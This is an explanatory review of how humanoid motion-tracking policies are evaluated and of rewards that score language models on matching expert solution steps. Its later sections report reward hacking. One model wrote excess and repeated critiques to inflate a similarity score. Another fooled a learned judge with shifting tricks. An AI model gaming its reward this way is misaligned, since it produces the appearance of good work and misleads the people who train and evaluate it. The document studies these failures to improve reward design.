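TWIST2 has the lowest keypoint error but misses half of the keyframes. If the errors covered only the keyframes that each policy reached, a better policy could easily look worse. Suppose 50 of 100 keyframes are easy. One policy reaches only those, with an average error of 0.317. Another reaches the same 50 with an error of 0.25, and 36 harder ones with an error of 0.48. The second policy's average is higher, at 0.346, although it was more accurate on the keyframes that both reached.

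This may not have happened. Wang and colleagues measure errors in the last three steps before each deadline but don't specify whether they include missed keyframes. They note only that TWIST2's low success rate indicates frequent failures. TWIST2 also has the highest joint error of the four policies, which a bias towards easy keyframes should have lowered too. Comparing errors on only the keyframes that all four policies reached would settle the question.

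MotionChallenge reports errors both up to the first failure and over the complete clip. Stopping at the first failure lowered the aligned error from 43.2 to 40.7 mm for HoloMotion v1.4.0, an older tracker that failed on 2% of clips. It made almost no difference for HoloMotion-2, which failed on 0.7%. No tracker changed rank, but all of them completed at least 98% of the clips. Stopping at the first failure can lower the error much more when half the attempts fail.

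*HIGenNTO* (Jayanti, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the bias by letting every attempt run to the end of the reference, even after a failure. But the average then includes the time the robot spends lying on the floor, so it no longer measures how accurately the robot moved while upright.

### Tests that use information outside the reward

A test is more informative if it measures something the training reward left out. The most direct test is whether the robot achieved the purpose of the movement. Jayanti and colleagues trained policies with full information about the scene to handle boxes, climb stairs and sit on chairs. They compared these policies with SONIC, which received the same reference motions but no scene information or extra training for the tasks.

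| Task | Policy | Joint-angle error | Position error of the root | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a box to another place on the floor | Trained for the task | 0.182 rad | 8 cm | 99.5% |
| | SONIC | 0.114 rad | 46 cm | 8.0% |
| Move a box from the floor to a table | Trained for the task | 0.296 rad | 13 cm | 71.1% |
| | SONIC | 0.100 rad | 53 cm | 0.0% |

In the table task, SONIC's joint angles were off by only about 6° on average, against 17° for the other policy, but it never got the box onto the table. It bent and reached almost as shown, but half a metre from where it should have been. The comparison is unfair to SONIC, but it shows that joint angles alone can't show that a robot did the job. Similarly, a character can copy a baseball pitch well and still miss the target with the ball.

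Peng and colleagues pushed the walking character as part of a wider test of recovery, which neither the reward nor the training covered. They pushed each character halfway through a movement, increasing the force by 10 newtons at a time until the character fell.

| Skill | Normalised return | Largest forward push | Largest sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.985 | 240 N | 300 N |
| Run | 0.951 | 720 N | 300 N |
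| Cartwheel | 0.804 | 200 N | 470 N |
| Spin kick | 0.748 | 690 N | 600 N |
| Backflip | 0.729 | 440 N | 100 N |

The return is a poor guide to robustness. The walking policy had the highest return but withstood only a third as much forward force as the running policy. Each push lasted a fifth of a second, so the strongest forward push each policy withstood would change the 45 kg character's speed by about 1.1 metres per second for walking and 3.2 for running. The backflip policy tolerated over four times as much force from behind as from the side. Each limit applies to a push at one moment of the movement, so a push at take-off or landing might give a very different result.

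Evaluators can also change the robot's body to find weaknesses that tests on the original body would miss. Li, Xu and colleagues compared a policy trained on many robot bodies with one that had the same amount of practice on a single body. On randomly altered versions of that single body, the policy trained on many bodies succeeded in 99.4% of 30-second tests, compared with 42.9% for the other policy.

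Tests on real hardware can expose a policy that relies on flaws in the simulator, but the number of trials is usually small. In a test by Liu, Ma and colleagues, a robot fetched a water bottle from a refrigerator in 16 of 20 attempts. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. A separate model planned the movements, so the tracker may not have caused all four failures.

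Each of these tests stops being an independent check once it becomes part of the reward. Liu, Qi and colleagues use HumanScore only for evaluation because an agent trained on it might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

### What to report

To let a reader distinguish faithful behaviour from a good score, an evaluator should report:

- which body parts each error covers, in which units, and whether it counts drift and lateness;
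- the exact rule for failure, with success rates for stricter and looser limits, as *Ada-BFM* does for the body;
- errors up to the first failure and over complete clips, plus errors on the clips that all the compared methods finished;
- results for each type of motion, since HoloMotion-2 completes 90% of all HumanTracker test clips but only 29% of the ground-level ones;
- the worst attempts and the results of separate training runs, as well as averages;
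- at least one test of something the reward left out, with the number of trials;
- videos of failures as well as successes, chosen by a rule fixed in advance.

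## What happens when language models are rewarded for matching expert steps?

A worked solution to a maths problem is also an expert demonstration. A designer can split it into steps, ask a language model for the next step, and reward the model more the more closely its step resembles the expert's.

The two usual ways to train a model on such problems have known weaknesses. *Supervised fine-tuning*, the text version of behaviour cloning, teaches the model to predict the expert's solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a small model can overfit long solutions. Reinforcement learning with a *final-answer reward* gives credit only for a correct result, so the model learns little from very hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. When they all fail, they earn the same reward, so the model can't learn which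 attempt was best.

### From a solution to a reward

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, tried a step-by-step reward on 1,000 difficult maths questions. Their expert was DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model. Another model rewrote R1's solutions as numbered steps with short titles, and the researchers discarded any that didn't fit the format.

A solution with N steps gives N − 1 training examples. In example k, the model receives the problem and the expert's first k − 1 steps. It reasons in a private draft and then writes step k. The reward ignores the draft and compares only the written step with the expert's:

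r = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the two texts, and M is the length of the passages they share. To find M, a program takes the longest run of text that occurs in both, then searches for further matches to the left and right of it. Identical steps score 1, and steps with nothing in common score 0. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The model makes eight attempts at each step. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. Deng and colleagues skip examples where all eight rewards are nearly equal.

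Most parts of this method have a counterpart in motion tracking:

| Motion tracking | Matching expert steps |
|---|---|
| Reference trajectory | The expert's solution |
| Time, or the phase variable | The number of the current step |
| Target | The expert's next step |
| Tracking error | Difference between the two texts |
| Target update rate | Step length (shorter steps mean more targets per solution) |
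| Reference state initialization | Starting from part of the expert's solution |

A robot has to continue from wherever its last action left it, whereas here each example ends after one step and the next starts from the expert's text. As with behaviour cloning, the model is therefore never trained to recover from its own mistakes.

### Two correct steps with different scores

To solve 2(x + 3) = 14, the expert might multiply out the bracket and write 2x + 6 = 14. Dividing both sides by 2 is equally valid and gives x + 3 = 7. The table applies the formula to these steps and two others, counting spaces as characters.

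| Model's next step | Correct? | M | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 6 = 14 | Yes | 11 | 22 | 1.00 |
| 2x + 3 = 14 | No | 10 | 22 | 0.91 |
| x + 3 = 7 | Yes | 7 | 20 | 0.70 |
| 14 = 2x + 6 | Yes | 6 | 22 | 0.55 |

The wrong equation earns more than either correct alternative, and the expert's equation loses almost half its reward when its sides are swapped. If each step appeared twice in eight attempts, the average reward would be 0.79, and GRPO would make the wrong equation more likely and both correct alternatives less likely. It would stop making the wrong equation more likely only once the model wrote the expert's version so often that the average rose above 0.91.

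Tracking error is useful partly because a small error means the motion is nearly right, as when a knee is one degree off. Text similarity lacks this property, since an equation that is one character off may be false. Rewarding it could teach a model to imitate the expert's notation and phrasing instead of the mathematics.

Deng and colleagues got better results when they also gave the model the title of the expert's next step. With a title such as "Expand the bracket", the low score for dividing is fairer, because the title specifies which operation to perform. But the title doesn't change the scores of the wrong equation or the swapped one.

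### What the reward achieved

Deng and colleagues used several methods to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same questions. The table shows the average of seven accuracy scores from four maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's written solutions | 16.3% |
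| Final-answer reward | 24.5% |
| Final-answer reward, starting from partial expert solutions (R³) | 26.6% |
| Similarity reward for the whole solution | 25.9% |
| Similarity reward for each step | 27.6% |
| Similarity reward for each step, then final-answer reward | 28.3% |

The clearest result is that fine-tuning on these solutions made the model much worse, while the similarity reward did not. The smaller differences are less certain. The reported average for the step-by-step reward is 27.6%, but its seven listed scores average 26.9%. The averages in the other rows match their scores, so this may be a misprint. At 26.9%, the step-by-step reward's lead over R³ would be only 0.3 points. Some of the scores come from a single attempt at each of 30 exam problems, where one more correct answer would raise the overall average by about half a point.

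These benchmarks check the model's answers, whereas the similarity reward didn't. The gain over the untrained model therefore suggests that the model learned more than the expert's phrasing. Its solutions stayed about the same length, so the gain didn't come from writing more.

Deng and colleagues then applied the method to software repair, using 5,000 recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared only the agent's commands, not its explanations. When told which files to repair, the model fixed 14.8% of the problems, compared with 5.8% before training. SWE-Gym-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same base model, fixed 8.4%. But SWE-Gym-7B learned from different recordings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

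### Accepting more than one good step

*PRO-CUA* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer, using a separate model to judge whether each proposed action would advance the task. It avoids rewarding matches with expert actions because doing so can penalise valid alternatives. Such a judge can also score actions in situations the expert never encountered, but it can make mistakes.

Another option is to ask the expert more than once. In *ActionOPD*, Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) sample three actions from a teacher model in each situation. A student's action earns 1 if it has the same meaning as one of them, plus up to 0.5 if it matches more than one. A valid action that matches none earns 0, and an invalid one earns −1. A program compares the names and inputs of software tools, and a language model judges the remaining differences. Swapping the sides of an equation should not lower the reward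 under such a rule.

Rare alternatives can still go unrewarded. If the teacher divided first one time in five, there would be a 51% chance that none of three samples included that option, and the student would then earn nothing for dividing first.

Yuan and colleagues also carry out the best of the student's four proposed actions and continue from there, so the student trains in situations its own actions lead to. This raised the average score on four benchmarks outside the training data by 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the student and teacher.

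Exact matching suits tasks in which two actions can be recognized as the same even when they are worded differently. *Apprentice* (2026) trains game-playing agents with a reward of 1 for an action that has the same effect on the keyboard, mouse or other controls as the expert's, 0 for any other valid action, even one that is just as good, and −0.5 for an invalid action.

### Evidence of reward hacking

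Deng and colleagues report no test of whether their model exploited the similarity score. The most direct evidence comes from a different task, writing critiques similar to human ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) first rewarded *recall*, the share of the human points that the model's critique covered, and the model learned to write too many critiques. A score that also took irrelevant points into account worked for longer, but late in training the model repeated identical critiques, and its similarity reward rose while its reward for correct final judgements fell.

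Deng and colleagues' formula partly protects against these tricks, because extra text increases T. Writing 2x + 6 = 14 twice would lower the reward from 1 to 0.67. A model that wrote a solution ten times as long as the expert's step could earn at most 0.18. The formula could still reward subtler imitation, such as copying the expert's symbols around a wrong number.

Repetition is a greater risk when a reward searches a complete solution for matches. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore credits a match only if it comes later in the reference than every match already credited. This resembles the ordered coverage that Huey and colleagues used for video. *StructReward* (2026) also matches steps in order and uses each reference step only once, but it compares the steps' numerical or symbolic results instead of their wording. In the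 algebra example, this comparison could distinguish 2x + 3 = 14 from the correct equation, but x + 3 = 7 would still differ from the expert's result.

A reference can also prevent some kinds of reward hacking. In an example from *STAR* (2026), a model looks up the same airport twice. A reward that ignores the earlier conversation gives credit for the useless second call, while one that compares the call with the ideal response, a direct answer, gives it 0.

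There is little reason to rely on similarity alone when a program can check the result. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends keeping the outcome of running the code as the main reward and adding similarity as a signal when successes are rare.

### Learning the judge from demonstrations

A designer can train a judge to tell the expert's answers from the model's, much as a discriminator does in motion imitation, instead of choosing a similarity formula. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both the answering model and the judge. The judge sees an expert answer and a model answer to the same question, reasons about them, and labels one as the expert's or declares a tie.

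For maths, the judge earns 1 for correctly picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure. The answering model earns 1 if the judge mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The answering model's private reasoning isn't compared with anything, so it can use any reasoning to reach its answer.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned judge | Final-answer reward |
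|---|---|---|---|
| Combine four numbers to make 24 (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General maths (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not available |

The learned judge did almost as well as the final-answer reward on the number puzzle, where answers are easy to check. The gap was larger in general maths, where the judge may have to solve the problem itself to tell which answer is right. A learned judge is most useful for poetry, which has no correct answer to check. But GPT-5 decided which poems were better, and its judgments may differ from a human reader's.

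When Cai and colleagues trained the judge only on recent answers, the answering model cycled through tricks that the judge could no longer detect, until the judge rated every comparison a tie. Mixing in older answers prevented this. A judge that didn't reason before giving a verdict also ended up rating everything a tie, which left the answering model with no useful signal. In their poetry experiments, the rewards oscillated even with the complete method. Training also took more updates than with a final-answer reward, and each update took 15 to 32% longer.

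A judge can also learn to recognise the expert's style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar try to discourage this in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They count a model's solution as a good example if it reaches the expert's final answer, and they insert errors into expert solutions to make bad examples. Their judge therefore learns partly from final-answer checks, although it doesn't need a separate checking program.

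Even so, the learned reward sometimes rose without a lasting gain in accuracy. When used only to choose the best of 16 sampled solutions, it beat random choice in 26 of 27 settings. A reward can evidently be good enough to rank a fixed set of answers and still be an unreliable training target.

### How often to compare

Deng and colleagues compared only two step sizes, the whole solution and the numbered steps. The numbered steps scored higher, by 1.7 points according to the reported averages or 1.0 according to the individual scores. But that version also started from partial expert solutions and produced many more training examples, so step length may not explain the difference.

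Fanconi and colleagues varied how often their judge scored a solution. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| When the judge scores | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| Every 15 tokens | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Every token | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| No judge, supervised fine-tuning | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |

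Giving each solution a single score worked best here, and in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset overall. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors in scoring individual tokens, which make frequent scores noisy. Their method also averages all the scores for a solution and applies the result to every token, so more frequent scoring gave the model no information about which part of its solution to change. Providing that information is supposed to be the main benefit of step-by-step rewards.

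This experiment varied how often a learned judge gave a score, not how much text each expert step contained. None of the studies above varies step length while holding the starting points and the amount of training data fixed, so the best step length for a similarity reward is unknown. The results on target update rates for robots can't be used to determine it, because text has no equivalent of a body moving smoothly between two targets.
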